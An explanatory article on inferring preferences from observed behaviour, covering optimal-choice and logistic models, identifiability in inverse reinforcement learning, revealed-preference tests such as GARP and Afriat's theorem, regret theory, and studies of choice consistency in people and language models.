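# Inferring preferences from observed behaviour: optimality, regret and revealed-preference models

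## Trajectories, policies and choices: the concepts needed

Inferring preferences from observed behaviour means working out what people value by looking at what they do or choose. Economists do this to predict how people would respond to measures that no government has tried. Denmark, for instance, has long taxed new cars at one of the highest rates in the world, and the rate has varied so little that past data contain almost no tax cuts to learn from. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes how economists instead estimated what Danish buyers want from a car, then computed what the same buyers would do under other tax rates.

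Machine-learning researchers instead use inferred preferences to train systems. Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to collect a numerical reward, but it is hard to write down a reward for tasks such as cleaning a table or scrambling an egg. Reward learning therefore estimates the reward from human behaviour or judgements. When the evidence is a person's own behaviour, the method is called inverse reinforcement learning.

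The same behaviour can fit many different values. Suppose a driver takes a detour around a toll road. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on travel behaviour, lists six possible explanations. The driver may mind the price, have a child to drop at school by a deadline, lack access to a suitable vehicle, have incomplete information about the roads, or be avoiding congestion caused by other travellers. The sixth possibility is a gap in the GPS data. Only the first is about how the driver values money, but an analyst who assumes that the driver had full information and a free choice, and that the records are perfect, will attribute all six to a dislike of tolls.

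Inferring values from behaviour requires a choice model, which is an assumption about how values produce choices. Some choice models treat behaviour as optimal, or as optimal with some noise. Others build on regret, which is how far a choice falls short of a better alternative. Revealed-preference models assume only that the choices fit some single ranking of the options.

### States, actions and values

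Much of this research uses a Markov decision process to describe a person acting over time. At each moment the world is in some state, the person takes an action, and the world moves to a next state, perhaps partly by chance. The state, action and next state form a transition. Each transition has a reward, a number for how good or bad it is for that person. A sequence of states and actions is a trajectory, and a short piece of one is a segment.

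The return of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, with the reward $t$ steps ahead multiplied by $\gamma^t$. The discount factor $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1. When $\gamma = 1$, later rewards count in full and the problem is undiscounted.

A policy is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state (nothing to do with tax policy). An optimal policy achieves the highest expected return from every state. Three quantities follow from it:

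- The state value $V(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ onwards under optimal behaviour.
- The action value $Q(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ first and behaving optimally afterwards, so $Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}[r + \gamma V(s')]$, where $r$ is the reward of the transition and $s'$ the next state.
- The optimal advantage $A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$ is the change in expected return from taking $a$ instead of acting optimally. It is zero for an optimal action and negative for any other.

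A small example shows how these differ. A person stands one step from a goal and can either go or stay. Each action gives a reward of −1. "Go" also reaches the goal, which gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode, while "stay" changes nothing. Rewards are not discounted. The best plan is to go at once, so $V = 10 - 1 = 9$. Someone who stays gets −1 and can still get 9 from the same position, so $Q(\text{stay}) = -1 + 9 = 8$.

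| Action | Reward in the step | Q | A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Stay | −1 | 8 | −1 |

The immediate reward for "stay" is 10 lower than for "go", but its advantage is only 1 lower, because the goal is still available on the next step.

### From values to choices

People do not always take the best option, and a choice model has to allow for that. The usual device is the logistic choice rule, under which people choose the higher-scoring option more often, and how much more often depends only on the difference in scores:

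$$P(a \text{ over } b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\,[\text{score}(a) - \text{score}(b)]}}$$

With more than two options, the probability of choosing each is proportional to $e^{\beta \cdot \text{score}}$. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how closely choices follow the scores, and *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) treats it as a measure of how rational the person is. When $\beta = 0$, a person choosing between two options is equally likely to pick either, and as $\beta$ grows, the probability of picking the higher-scoring one approaches 1. Everything below uses $\beta = 1$. The same rule is called Boltzmann choice in machine learning, the Luce-Shepard rule in psychology, multinomial logit in econometrics and, for paired comparisons, the Bradley-Terry model in statistics.

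The formula does not specify the score. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, write it so that the score can be either reward or advantage. In the example, if the score is the advantage, the gap is 1 and the person prefers "go" with probability $1/(1+e^{-1})$, about 0.73. If the score is the reward collected in the step, the gap is 10 and the preference is near certain (above 0.9999). Using $Q$ as the score gives 0.73 again, since $V$ is the same for both actions and cancels.

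Economists derive the logistic curve from a chooser who makes no mistakes. Each option's worth includes a private shock, such as a sore foot or a phone call, that the chooser feels but an observer cannot see. The chooser takes whichever option is best with the shocks included. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (Kang, 2026) proves that if the shocks are independent and follow the Gumbel distribution (a bell-like curve with a longer right tail), the choice probabilities are exactly the logistic ones. In the example, the shock in favour of "stay" exceeds the one in favour of "go" by more than 1 about 27% of the time.

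Kang also derives the same probabilities from a chooser who has no private shocks but gets a bonus for keeping their behaviour random. We cannot distinguish these two choosers from any record of states and actions. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to identify mistakes directly from the data, because the 27% of "stay" choices are sensible decisions on the first account and only randomness on the second.

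### Fitting values to choices

The analyst fits the rule by finding the scores that make the observed choices most probable, a method called maximum likelihood. Suppose a person chooses between "go" and "stay" 100 times and chooses "go" 73 times. If $p$ is the probability of choosing "go", the likelihood of this record is $p^{73}(1-p)^{27}$, which peaks at $p = 0.73$. Inverting the logistic function then gives a score difference of $\ln(0.73/0.27)$, or about 1.

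The same method works for larger problems, with a neural network in place of the single number. For each comparison, the network assigns a probability to the option the person preferred. Training reduces the sum of the negative logarithms of these probabilities, called the cross-entropy loss. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences.

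The 100 choices determine only the difference in score between going and staying, which is 1. An analyst who takes the score to be advantage concludes that wasting a step loses 1 unit of value. An analyst who takes it to be immediate reward concludes that going brings in 1 more than staying in that step, and hence that the goal is worth 1. If the person chose by advantage, the first analyst is right and the second has put the goal at a tenth of its value, although both used the same record and formula.

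The 27 "stay" choices let the analyst estimate how much higher "go" scores. If the person had chosen "go" all 100 times, the likelihood would keep rising as the score difference grew, and the analyst could conclude only that "go" scores higher. Jeon and colleagues likewise treat perfectly rational choices as inequalities that the reward must satisfy. Under the logistic rule, the analyst can infer the strength of a preference only from how often people choose against it. Even then, the unit is arbitrary, because doubling every reward and halving $\beta$ leaves all the probabilities unchanged.

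### Identifiable and misspecified models

Collecting more data does not always help. Econometricians call this the problem of identification, which *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (Rawat, 2026) describes as whether data can separate the true model from alternatives that would look the same. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) uses a practical version for reward learning, in which a choice model is identifiable if unlimited data from it would determine the values, up to differences that do not change optimal behaviour.

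The example shows why the definition needs its last clause. If the goal is worth 5 instead of 10, $V$ drops to 4 and $Q(\text{stay})$ to 3, but $A(\text{stay})$ is still −1, so a person who chooses by advantage behaves exactly as before. This change is a case of potential-based shaping, which adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward of each transition, where $\Phi$ is any function of states that is zero at the end of the episode. Such shaping does not change optimal behaviour. Here $\Phi$ is 5 at the starting state, which lowers the reward for "go" from 9 to 4 and leaves the reward for "stay" at −1.

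Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, count such ambiguity as harmless if every reward that fits the data leads to the same result in the intended use. That condition can fail. A goal worth −3 also fits the choices, because the person loses 1 with each further step and can stop the losses only by reaching the goal. If the episode instead ended after one step whatever the person did, going would be best with a goal worth 10, but staying would be best with a goal worth −3, since the person would lose 1 rather than 4. Rawat and Rust make the general point that rewards which produce identical behaviour in one environment can produce different behaviour once the transitions change.

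The ambiguity would be worse if the person chose by the reward in the step. Adding 2 to both rewards makes them 11 and +1. The difference is still 10, so the person's choices stay the same, and no number of them can distinguish the new rewards from the old. But staying now earns 1 every time, without limit, so the best plan is never to reach the goal. The choices therefore do not determine what the person should do, even in the environment where the analyst observed them.

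Misspecification is a separate problem. A model is misspecified when people do not choose as it assumes, and more data then only make the analyst more confident in the wrong values. The goal valued at 1 was one example, and a mistaken discount factor is another. If the person discounts at 0.9 per step, $Q(\text{stay})$ is $-1 + 0.9 \times 9 = 7.1$, the advantage is −1.9, and they prefer "go" with probability 0.87. An analyst who assumes no discounting will infer that the penalty for a step is 1.9, when it is actually 1.

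Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the standard models of noisy or exact optimality are robust to some wrong assumptions, but that even a mild error in the discount factor or the transitions can cause very large errors in the inferred reward. They doubt that any model will ever be free of misspecification, since a full account of how preferences produce behaviour would solve much of cognitive science. They are probably right, except perhaps for very narrow tasks, so a model's usefulness depends on which errors it is robust to.

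### Actors and judges

The person in the example could be an actor or a judge. An actor stands in front of the goal and either goes or stays, which produces a trajectory. Inverse reinforcement learning uses data of this kind. A judge compares trajectories and states a preference, perhaps after watching one recording of someone going and another of someone staying. These stated preferences are the data for preference-based reinforcement learning, also known as reinforcement learning from human feedback.

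Jeon and colleagues distinguish judging from acting by the options the person chooses from. A judge picks between two visible trajectories, while an actor picks from everything they could have done, a set that nobody writes down. One demonstration can therefore rule out more candidate rewards than one comparison, but only if the analyst has guessed the set correctly. A wrong guess about which vehicles were available to the driver on the detour is enough to make the analyst mistake a constraint for a preference.

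The recordings that judges see come from a behaviour policy, which is whatever policy produced them, good or bad. It might belong to a clumsy robot or a half-trained program. With judges, the uncertainty is instead about why they prefer one recording. They may be expressing their own values, responding to how capable the policy behind it seems, or both. Of the nine cases that follow, the first four, from shoppers to bidders in advertising auctions, are about actors, and the other five, from a delivery van to language models, are about judges.

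"Regret" has three meanings in these cases. Anticipated regret is what a person expects to feel if the option they turned down proves better. Models such as the one in *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) include it by comparing two gambles' payoffs outcome by outcome. Hindsight regret is how much more a repeated player would have gained by playing the best single fixed action throughout. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) uses it to model actors who are still learning. Segment regret is the sum of negated optimal advantages over a segment (1 for a single "stay"). It is an alternative to partial return, the sum of the segment's rewards, as the score that judges use. In a variant, policy-labelled regret, the behaviour policy rather than the optimal one continues after the action.

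## Shoppers and gamblers: revealed preference and regret theory

Economists once explained purchases by the utility, or satisfaction, that shoppers get from goods, although nobody could observe it. In 1938 the American economist Paul Samuelson complained that even the most modern analysis still showed "vestigial traces of the utility concept". He proposed to start from the purchases instead. According to Econlib's *Paul Anthony Samuelson*, he wanted to tell from a consumer's choices whether a change in prices had left that person better or worse off.

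If a shopper buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded another, she reveals a preference for the first. Samuelson required that she never reveal the opposite preference on another day, a condition economists now call the weak axiom of revealed preference. The shopper below violates it. She has €10 to spend on fruit in each of two weeks, and the prices of apples and pears swap in the second.

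| Week | Apple | Pear | Basket bought | Its cost | Cost of the other week's basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €1 | €2 | 2 apples, 4 pears | €10 | €8 |
| 2 | €2 | €1 | 4 apples, 2 pears | €10 | €8 |

In week 1 she could have bought the other basket and had €2 left for more fruit. If she would always rather have more fruit, she must strictly prefer the first basket. In week 2 the same reasoning shows that she strictly prefers the second, so no single ranking of baskets fits both purchases.

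A contradiction can also run through a chain, with basket A revealed preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. The generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP) rules out these cases too. On occasion $t$, the shopper faces prices $p_t$ and buys basket $x_t$. Basket $x_t$ is directly revealed preferred to $x_s$ if $p_t \cdot x_s \le p_t \cdot x_t$, meaning that $x_s$ was affordable when the shopper bought $x_t$. GARP requires that if a chain of such comparisons leads from $x_t$ to $x_s$, then $x_t$ was not strictly cheaper than $x_s$ on occasion $s$.

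### What Afriat's theorem recovers

Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that this condition is all that utility maximisation implies for a finite record of purchases. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, states the theorem as an equivalence. The purchases satisfy GARP exactly when some continuous utility function, in which more is better and extra units add less and less, would have led to every one of them. Both conditions hold exactly when there are numbers $u_t$ and positive numbers $\lambda_t$ such that, for every pair of occasions,

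$$u_s - u_t \le \lambda_t\, p_t \cdot (x_s - x_t).$$

Here $u_t$ is the utility of the basket bought on occasion $t$, and $\lambda_t$ is the utility of an extra euro on that occasion. Under the inequality, the utility of basket $s$ can exceed that of basket $t$ by at most the value of the extra money basket $s$ would have cost. *Does Anxiety Improve Economic Decision-Making?* (2026) recounts that Diewert (1973) showed that a linear programme can check Afriat's condition, and that Varian (1982) proved the condition equivalent to GARP.

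For the fruit shopper the inequalities are $u_2 - u_1 \le -2\lambda_1$ and $u_1 - u_2 \le -2\lambda_2$. Adding them gives $0 \le -2(\lambda_1 + \lambda_2)$, which is impossible when both $\lambda$s are positive. Suppose she had instead bought 2 apples and 6 pears in week 2. That basket would have cost €14 in week 1, more than she spent that week, so her first purchase does not show that she prefers the first basket to it. The inequalities become $u_2 - u_1 \le 4\lambda_1$ and $u_1 - u_2 \le -2\lambda_2$. With both $\lambda$s set to 1, any value of $u_2 - u_1$ from 2 to 4 satisfies both. The analyst learns that she prefers the second basket but not by how much.

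The test also requires budget lines that cross. If both prices had doubled while she still had €10, she could not have afforded her first basket in week 2, so nothing she bought then could have been inconsistent with her first choice.

Unlike the logistic choice rule, GARP does not allow for noise, so a single slip rules out every possible ranking. Afriat therefore proposed a score, the critical cost efficiency index. It is the largest fraction by which one can multiply every budget, when deciding what was affordable, so that the contradictions disappear. The fruit shopper scores 0.8, since a budget of €8 would have only just covered each rejected basket. A score of 1 normally means that the choices fit a single ranking, although Andrews points out that the score can also be 1 when GARP fails, if a rejected basket cost exactly the whole budget.

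### Budget choices in Dutch households

Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, gave this test to 1,182 adults from a panel designed to represent the Dutch-speaking population of the Netherlands. Each participant made 25 choices online, each time dividing points between two accounts. A randomly drawn budget line set how many points in one account they had to give up for a point in the other. At the end the computer picked one round and paid €0.25 for every point in one of its two accounts, each equally likely to be chosen, so each choice was a gamble as well as a purchase at given prices.

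The average score was 0.881, so budgets had to shrink by about 12% on average to remove a participant's contradictions. Scores varied widely. In slides on the same experiment, Silverman (2015) gives a median of 0.930, with a quarter of participants at 0.998 or above and a tenth at 0.676 or below. Older participants scored about 5 percentage points lower than younger ones, and people with low incomes about 3 points lower than people with high incomes. More educated participants scored about 2.5 points higher than less educated ones, and men about 2.5 points higher than women. Willingness to take risks had almost no relation to the score.

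Choi and colleagues then compared the scores with household wealth. When the person who ran a household's finances scored one standard deviation higher, the household had 15–19% more wealth, after allowing for income, education, occupation and family structure. Also allowing for income in earlier years barely changed the estimate. Households reported their own wealth, and the main sample had only 517 households, so the size of the effect is uncertain. People who take care over an online task may also take care over their savings. Still, the pattern suggests many of the contradictions were slips and not unusual tastes. We cannot tell from the score which of two contradictory choices was the slip, because choices alone do not separate values from mistakes.

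A high score is also weaker evidence than it looks. Twenty-nine participants put all their points at the same end of the line in almost every round. Someone who cared about only one account would choose this way, but both accounts were equally likely to pay, and the favoured one was often the more expensive. To detect such behaviour, Choi and colleagues combined each person's choices with a mirror image in which the accounts were swapped. Someone who cared only about the money should have been just as consistent on the combined set, but the average score fell from 0.881 to 0.733.

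### The same test on language models

In *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) ran a similar experiment on GPT-3.5-Turbo, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The model divided 100 points between two goods in 25 tasks. The researchers repeated this 100 times in each of four settings: risky assets, payments now or in a month, money for oneself or a stranger, and meat or tomatoes. The model's average scores ranged from 0.997 to 0.999, while those of Americans given the same tasks ranged from 0.963 to 0.985. The test was demanding enough to make these scores informative, since 99.9% of simulated random choosers broke GARP.

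The consistency depended on how the choices were presented. The original prompt gave prices as the amount of a good that one point would buy. When Chen and colleagues instead gave the number of points that one unit cost, the budgets were unchanged, but the average score fell to 0.698 for money shared with a stranger and to about 0.9 in the other settings. Offering 11 fixed options in place of a free division lowered the scores to between 0.780 and 0.908. Both changes also made people less consistent, but to a smaller degree.

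The model could have earned even its original scores without weighing one good against the other. A chooser who always spends half the points on each good will pass perfectly, because that rule maximises the product of the two quantities. Choi and colleagues raise the same possibility for people, who may use a simple rule to cope with a complex task. The ranking revealed by their choices would then come from the rule and might not be their true ranking.

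Newer studies have used more models and separated different kinds of consistency. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) had twelve models choose between investment portfolios described by expected return and risk. The choices were largely transitive, meaning that a model that preferred A to B and B to C nearly always preferred A to C. Transitivity scores ranged from 0.857 to 1.000, where 1 is perfect. The models did much worse on independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires the odds between two options to stay the same when a third is added. The added portfolio was strictly worse than one of the other two, yet it shifted the odds so much that scores ranged from 0.122 to 0.920. Buchanan and Foster conclude that the order of a model's preferences is fairly stable but their strength is not.

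Moral choices were less consistent. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, showed five models pairs of short stories, each describing a violation of a different moral principle, such as loyalty or fairness, and asked which was worse. In 36 of 60 sets of choices, a single ranking of the principles agreed with the model's majority choice on every pair. Only 8 sets passed when the model had to follow the ranking at least 90% of the time. Reversing the order of the two stories changed the ranking, or the pattern of contradictions, in 26 of 30 comparisons.

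Wasson and colleagues also averaged each model's answers over all the sets before testing them, as much research on AI morality does. This gave four of the five models a tidy ranking that resembled the one typical of human participants. For three of those four, the ranking matched none of the individual sets. An analyst who pools answers before checking them for consistency can therefore infer values that appear in none of the individual sets.

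Both experiments took the model's choice from a single token, the unit of text a model produces at each step, with no reasoning beforehand, so they may not describe models that deliberate before answering. Andrews cites tests of whether models obey the axioms of expected utility, the standard theory of choice among gambles. These tests found widespread violations, but fewer when models used more reasoning. Andrews also proposes penalising inconsistency during training, which would need no human labels because the check uses only the model's own answers. Andrews treats this penalty as a supplement to other training because it could make a model coherent but could not make its goals good.

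### When the menu matters

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen argued in *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993) that nobody can tell whether a set of choices is consistent without referring to something outside those choices, such as the chooser's objectives, values or norms.

*Choice, internal consistency, and rationality* (Bhattacharyya, Pattanaik and Xu, 2009) discusses two of Amartya Sen's examples. In the first, a party guest is offered a tray with several pears and one apple, and takes a pear. Had there been two apples, he would have taken one. Adding an apple seems to reverse his preference, but he likes apples better throughout and thinks it rude to take the last one. In the second, a woman agrees to have coffee with a man she has just met. He then adds that they could smoke marijuana instead, and she goes home because she has learned something about him from the new offer.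 An older example by Luce and Raiffa (1957) works the same way. A diner orders fish when the choice is fish or steak, but switches to steak on hearing that the kitchen also serves frog's legs and snails, which only good restaurants serve.

All three people break the very weak condition that adding options to a menu should not reverse a choice between two already on it. None of them seems irrational once we know their reasons, so choices can express values without being consistent. The Dutch participants who always filled the same account illustrate that consistent choices can also fail to express values.

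The usual reply is that the analyst has described the options badly. On one occasion the guest is choosing between a pear and the last apple, and on the other between a pear and an apple that isn't the last. Once the descriptions include this difference, his choices fit a single ranking. Bhattacharyya and colleagues generalise this reply. They pair each option with its menu, and treat two such pairs as the same option only if they match in the features that matter to the chooser.

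They nevertheless think that Sen's point survives, and they seem right. To decide which features matter, the analyst must already know something about the person's motives. If every feature counted, every change of menu would create new options and no option would ever appear twice, so no choice could contradict another and nobody could fail the test.

A more modest defence treats consistency as a hypothesis about particular settings, not as a definition of rationality. In the Dutch experiment, the computer drew the budgets at random and participants chose in private, so the menu gave them no information about the options and they had no reason to leave the last item for someone else. Contradictions in that setting are reasonable evidence of error. So are contradictions in language models' moral choices when the order of two stories changes, because the order gives no reason to rank them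 differently. In ordinary shopping, a discount may signal poor quality and a guest may be coming to dinner, so the analyst needs to know much more about the circumstances.

### Regret theory

The menu can also matter because people may care about what they turned down. Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden, in *Regret Theory* (1982), and David Bell, in *Regret in Decision Making under Uncertainty* (1982), independently built theories of choice on this idea. Experiments had shown that people depart from expected utility theory in regular ways, and all three argued that anticipated regret could explain many of these departures. This regret concerns a single choice, unlike hindsight regret, which covers a whole history of play.

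In Loomes and Sugden's version, getting $x$ without having chosen it has a value $c(x)$. Getting $x$ after turning down an option that would have paid $y$ has the value

$$c(x) + R\big(c(x) - c(y)\big),$$

where $R$ is negative when the rejected option would have been better (regret) and can be positive when it would have been worse (rejoicing). Suppose gambles $A$ and $B$ pay $a_j$ and $b_j$ if event $j$ happens, which has probability $p_j$. A person who averages these values over events prefers $A$ to $B$ when

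$$\sum_j p_j\, Q\big(c(a_j) - c(b_j)\big) > 0, \qquad Q(d) = d + R(d) - R(-d).$$

If $Q$ is a straight line, this is ordinary expected utility. Regret theory instead assumes that $Q$ gets steeper as the difference grows, so one large regret weighs more than two regrets half its size.

Under that assumption, perfectly stable values can produce a cycle. Take three gambles on the roll of a die:

| Roll | A | B | C |
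|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | £0 | £10 | £20 |
| 3 or 4 | £10 | £20 | £0 |
| 5 or 6 | £20 | £0 | £10 |

Suppose each £10 is worth 1 unit, regret subtracts the square of the shortfall, and rejoicing is ignored. Before regret, every gamble is worth 1 unit on average. Someone who chooses A over B falls 1 unit short on four of the six rolls, so the expected regret is 2/3 and the net value is 1/3. Someone who chooses B over A falls 2 units short on the other two rolls, so the expected regret is 4/3 and the net value is −1/3. The person therefore prefers A to B and, by the same arithmetic, B to C and C to A.

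A revealed-preference test would reject these choices, since no ranking has A above B, B above C and C above A. Any theory that values each gamble separately would predict indifference, because all three offer the same prizes with the same probabilities. The person's valuation of money and dislike of regret stayed the same across the choices, and only the pairing of prizes between the two gambles changed.

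The standard objection is that a trader could exploit such a person. Someone who holds A would pay a penny to swap it for C, another to swap C for B, and a third to return to A, ending up three pence poorer. Loomes and Sugden did not accept that the cycle is irrational. On their theory, having A after rejecting B is a different experience from having A after rejecting C. This is much like redescribing the guest's apple, but regret theory specifies in advance how the rejected option matters, so experiments can test the theory.

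### Experiments on cycles

Loomes, Chris Starmer and Sugden looked for the cycles directly in *Observing Violations of Transitivity by Experimental Methods* (1991). A typical test uses a long shot at a large prize, a likelier chance of a medium prize, and a small certain amount. Regret theory allows a cycle in only one direction. People may choose the likelier chance over the long shot and the certain amount over the likelier chance, but then choose the long shot over the certain amount. The possible regret at missing the large prize is greatest in that last comparison. If careless errors alone caused the cycles, both directions should be about equally common, but the researchers found significantly more cycles in the predicted direction.

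The way the experimenters displayed the gambles could also explain the cycle. Suppose that, out of 100 tickets, the medium gamble pays £8 on tickets 1–60 and the long shot pays on tickets 1–30. A table comparing the two needs separate columns for tickets 1–30 and 31–60, so the £8 appears twice. A table comparing the medium gamble with a certain £4 needs only one column for the £8. If people give a prize more weight when they see it twice, the medium gamble will look better against the long shot than against the certain amount, which is enough to produce the predicted cycle without any regret.

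Starmer and Sugden (1993) separated the two explanations in *Testing for Juxtaposition and Event-Splitting Effects*. They found that splitting an event into two columns strongly affected choices. Once they controlled for this, little remained of the effect they had earlier attributed to regret. The result seriously weakens the 1991 evidence, especially because it came from two supporters of the theory.

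Later experiments found few cycles of any kind. Michael Birnbaum and Ulrich Schmidt (2008), in *An Experimental Investigation of Violations of Transitivity in Choice under Uncertainty*, asked people the same questions more than once to estimate how often each answer was an error. Very few participants repeated an intransitive pattern. Aurélien Baillon, Han Bleichrodt and Alessandra Cillo (2015), in *A Tailor-Made Test of Intransitive Choice*, measured each person's values and sensitivity to regret, then built gambles on which regret theory predicted that person would choose in a cycle. They still saw few cycles. Wasson and colleagues cite several other studies in which human choices proved transitive once the model allowed for their randomness.

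People may nevertheless dislike large regrets. Bleichrodt, Cillo and Diecidue (2010), in *A Quantitative Measurement of Regret Theory*, estimated the function $Q$ for individual participants and found the predicted steepening, even after controlling for event-splitting. Most plausibly, anticipated regret affects how people compare gambles but seldom overrides a clear preference. If so, an analyst who assumes a single ranking will make small errors about most choices among gambles and larger ones when the options are close.

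### Regret over travel routes

Regret has had a second career in transport research, where it does not depend on uncertainty at all. A traveller who picks a cheap, slow route knows that a faster one was available and may mind giving up the time. Caspar Chorus (2010), in *A New Model of Random Regret Minimization*, gives route $i$ the regret

$$R_i = \sum_{j \ne i} \sum_m \ln\!\left(1 + e^{\beta_m (x_{jm} - x_{im})}\right),$$

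where $x_{im}$ is the level of attribute $m$ (such as time or cost) on route $i$, and $\beta_m$ is the weight that travellers give to it. The sum compares the route with every rival, one attribute at a time. A term is close to zero when the rival is much worse on that attribute, and it grows almost in proportion to the gap when the rival is much better. Being far behind on one attribute therefore costs more than being equally far ahead on another makes up for. Travellers choose each route with probability proportional to $e^{-R_i}$, which is the logistic rule with negative regret as the score.

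Suppose travellers choose among three routes, where faster routes have higher tolls, and they give a weight of −0.1 to each minute and −0.5 to each euro. Random utility maximisation, the usual model in the field, sums each route's weighted attributes and applies the logistic rule to the totals.

| Route | Time | Toll | Utility | Regret | Share by utility | Share by regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
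| Fast | 20 min | €6 | −5 | 3.88 | 33% | 26% |
| Middle | 30 min | €4 | −5 | 3.25 | 33% | 48% |
| Slow | 40 min | €2 | −5 | 3.88 | 33% | 26% |

The utilities are equal, so the utility model divides travellers evenly. The regret model favours the middle route because it is never far behind another route on any attribute. If the slow route closes, the remaining two have equal regret and split the traffic 50–50. With only two options, the regret model always gives the same probabilities as the utility model, so researchers need choices among three or more options to tell the models apart.

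*Random Regret Minimization for Consumer Choice Modeling* (Chorus, Sander van Cranenburgh and Thijs Dekker, 2014) reviewed 43 published comparisons of regret and utility models. In most of them, either the regret model or a hybrid, which used regret for some attributes and utility for others, fitted and predicted choices better than the utility model. The differences were usually quite small, so fit alone is weak evidence that travellers feel regret.

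The two models can still give very different forecasts. If 48% of travellers take the middle route, an analyst can make the utility model fit by adding a bonus to that route, perhaps for better scenery. When the slow route closes, this model keeps the odds between the two remaining routes fixed, so it predicts that the middle route will take 65% of the traffic. The regret model predicts 50%. Both models fit the original shares exactly, so only a change in the available routes would show which one better describes the travellers.

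## Drivers and bus engines: behaviour read as optimal

The transport models above treat each route as one option on a short list. A real city has too many routes to list, and a driver chooses turn by turn, with each turn limiting the later ones. To infer values from such behaviour, researchers usually assume that the person plans well, then look for rewards that would make the observed behaviour the best plan, or close to it.

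### When an observed policy is optimal

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, took the strict case, in which the person always acts optimally, and described every reward that fits. Suppose that the reward depends only on the state and that the observed policy $\pi$ takes one known action in each state. Let $R$ be the list of rewards for all states. Let $P_\pi$ be the table of probabilities of moving from each state to each other state under the policy, and $P_a$ the same table for someone who always takes action $a$. The value of following the policy is the reward of the current state plus the discounted value of the next one:

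$$V^\pi = R + \gamma P_\pi V^\pi, \qquad \text{so} \qquad V^\pi = (I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R.$$

The policy is optimal exactly when no other action, in any state, leads to better prospects. The current state's reward is the same whichever action the person takes, so it cancels, and the condition is $P_\pi V^\pi \ge P_a V^\pi$ for every action $a$ and every state. Substituting for $V^\pi$ gives a condition on the reward alone:

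$$(P_\pi - P_a)(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R \ge 0.$$

Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that $R = 0$ always satisfies the requirement that observed behaviour be optimal, because if nothing matters to the person, every policy is optimal, including the one they followed. Giving every state the same reward has the same effect.

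For example, suppose a taxi driver can wait for each fare at the station or the airport, and always picks the station. He goes to the station next wherever he is now, so the values of the two places differ only by their immediate rewards. The condition reduces to $R_{\text{station}} \ge R_{\text{airport}}$. Station and airport rewards of 5 and 1 satisfy it, as do 5 and 4.99, and 0 and 0.

Ng and Russell proposed choosing, from all the rewards that fit, one that separates the observed policy as far as possible from the alternatives. Their method also penalises large rewards and sets a maximum size. If that maximum is 1 and the penalty is small, the method gives the station a reward of 1 and the airport a reward of −1. The airport's negative reward comes entirely from the rule for breaking ties, because the driver has done nothing to show that he finds the airport unpleasant.

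The strict model also doesn't allow for mistakes. If the driver goes to the airport even once, both choices must have been optimal, so the two rewards must be equal. A single mistake therefore makes the analyst conclude that the driver doesn't care where he waits, whereas it makes the revealed-preference test of the last section fail.

### Maximum entropy

In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) assigned a probability to every route instead of assuming that drivers always take the best one. They described each route $\zeta$ by feature counts $f_\zeta$, such as miles of motorway and number of left turns, and assumed its reward is a weighted sum of these counts, $\theta \cdot f_\zeta$.

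Their starting point was a result by Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. If a simulated driver has the same average feature counts as the real ones, it earns the same average reward, whatever the true weights are. Many different mixtures of routes have the right averages, however. Ziebart and colleagues chose the mixture with the greatest entropy, meaning the most evenly spread one, so that the model favours no route for reasons that the features do not supply. When every turn has a certain result, this mixture is

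$$P(\zeta) = \frac{e^{\theta \cdot f_\zeta}}{Z(\theta)},$$

where $Z(\theta)$ is the sum of $e^{\theta \cdot f}$ over all routes from the same start to the same destination. This is the logistic choice rule with whole routes as the options and total reward as the score.

The analyst finds the weights by maximum likelihood. The slope of the average log-likelihood with respect to each weight is the average count of that weight's feature in the real trips minus the average the model predicts. If real drivers make fewer left turns than the model predicts, the analyst lowers the weight on left turns and recomputes the predictions. The likelihood peaks when the predicted and real averages match for every feature.

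Suppose three routes to work take 20, 21 and 30 minutes, and time is the only feature. A driver takes the 20-minute route 70 times and the 21-minute route 30 times. The table shows the penalty per minute that best fits these trips, and how the estimate changes with one more trip.

| Trips | Estimated cost of a minute |
|---|---|
| The original 100 | 0.85 |
| One more by the 21-minute route | 0.82 |
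| One more by the 30-minute route instead | 0.54 |

Under the strict model, all three records imply that the driver is indifferent to travel time, because the driver used routes of different lengths. Under the maximum-entropy model, a route that is one minute too long is only a little less likely than the best one, so small errors barely affect the estimate, but large ones still do. One 30-minute trip, perhaps to drop off a parcel, lowers the estimated penalty for each extra minute by more than a third, so analysts who use this method need to clean their data first.

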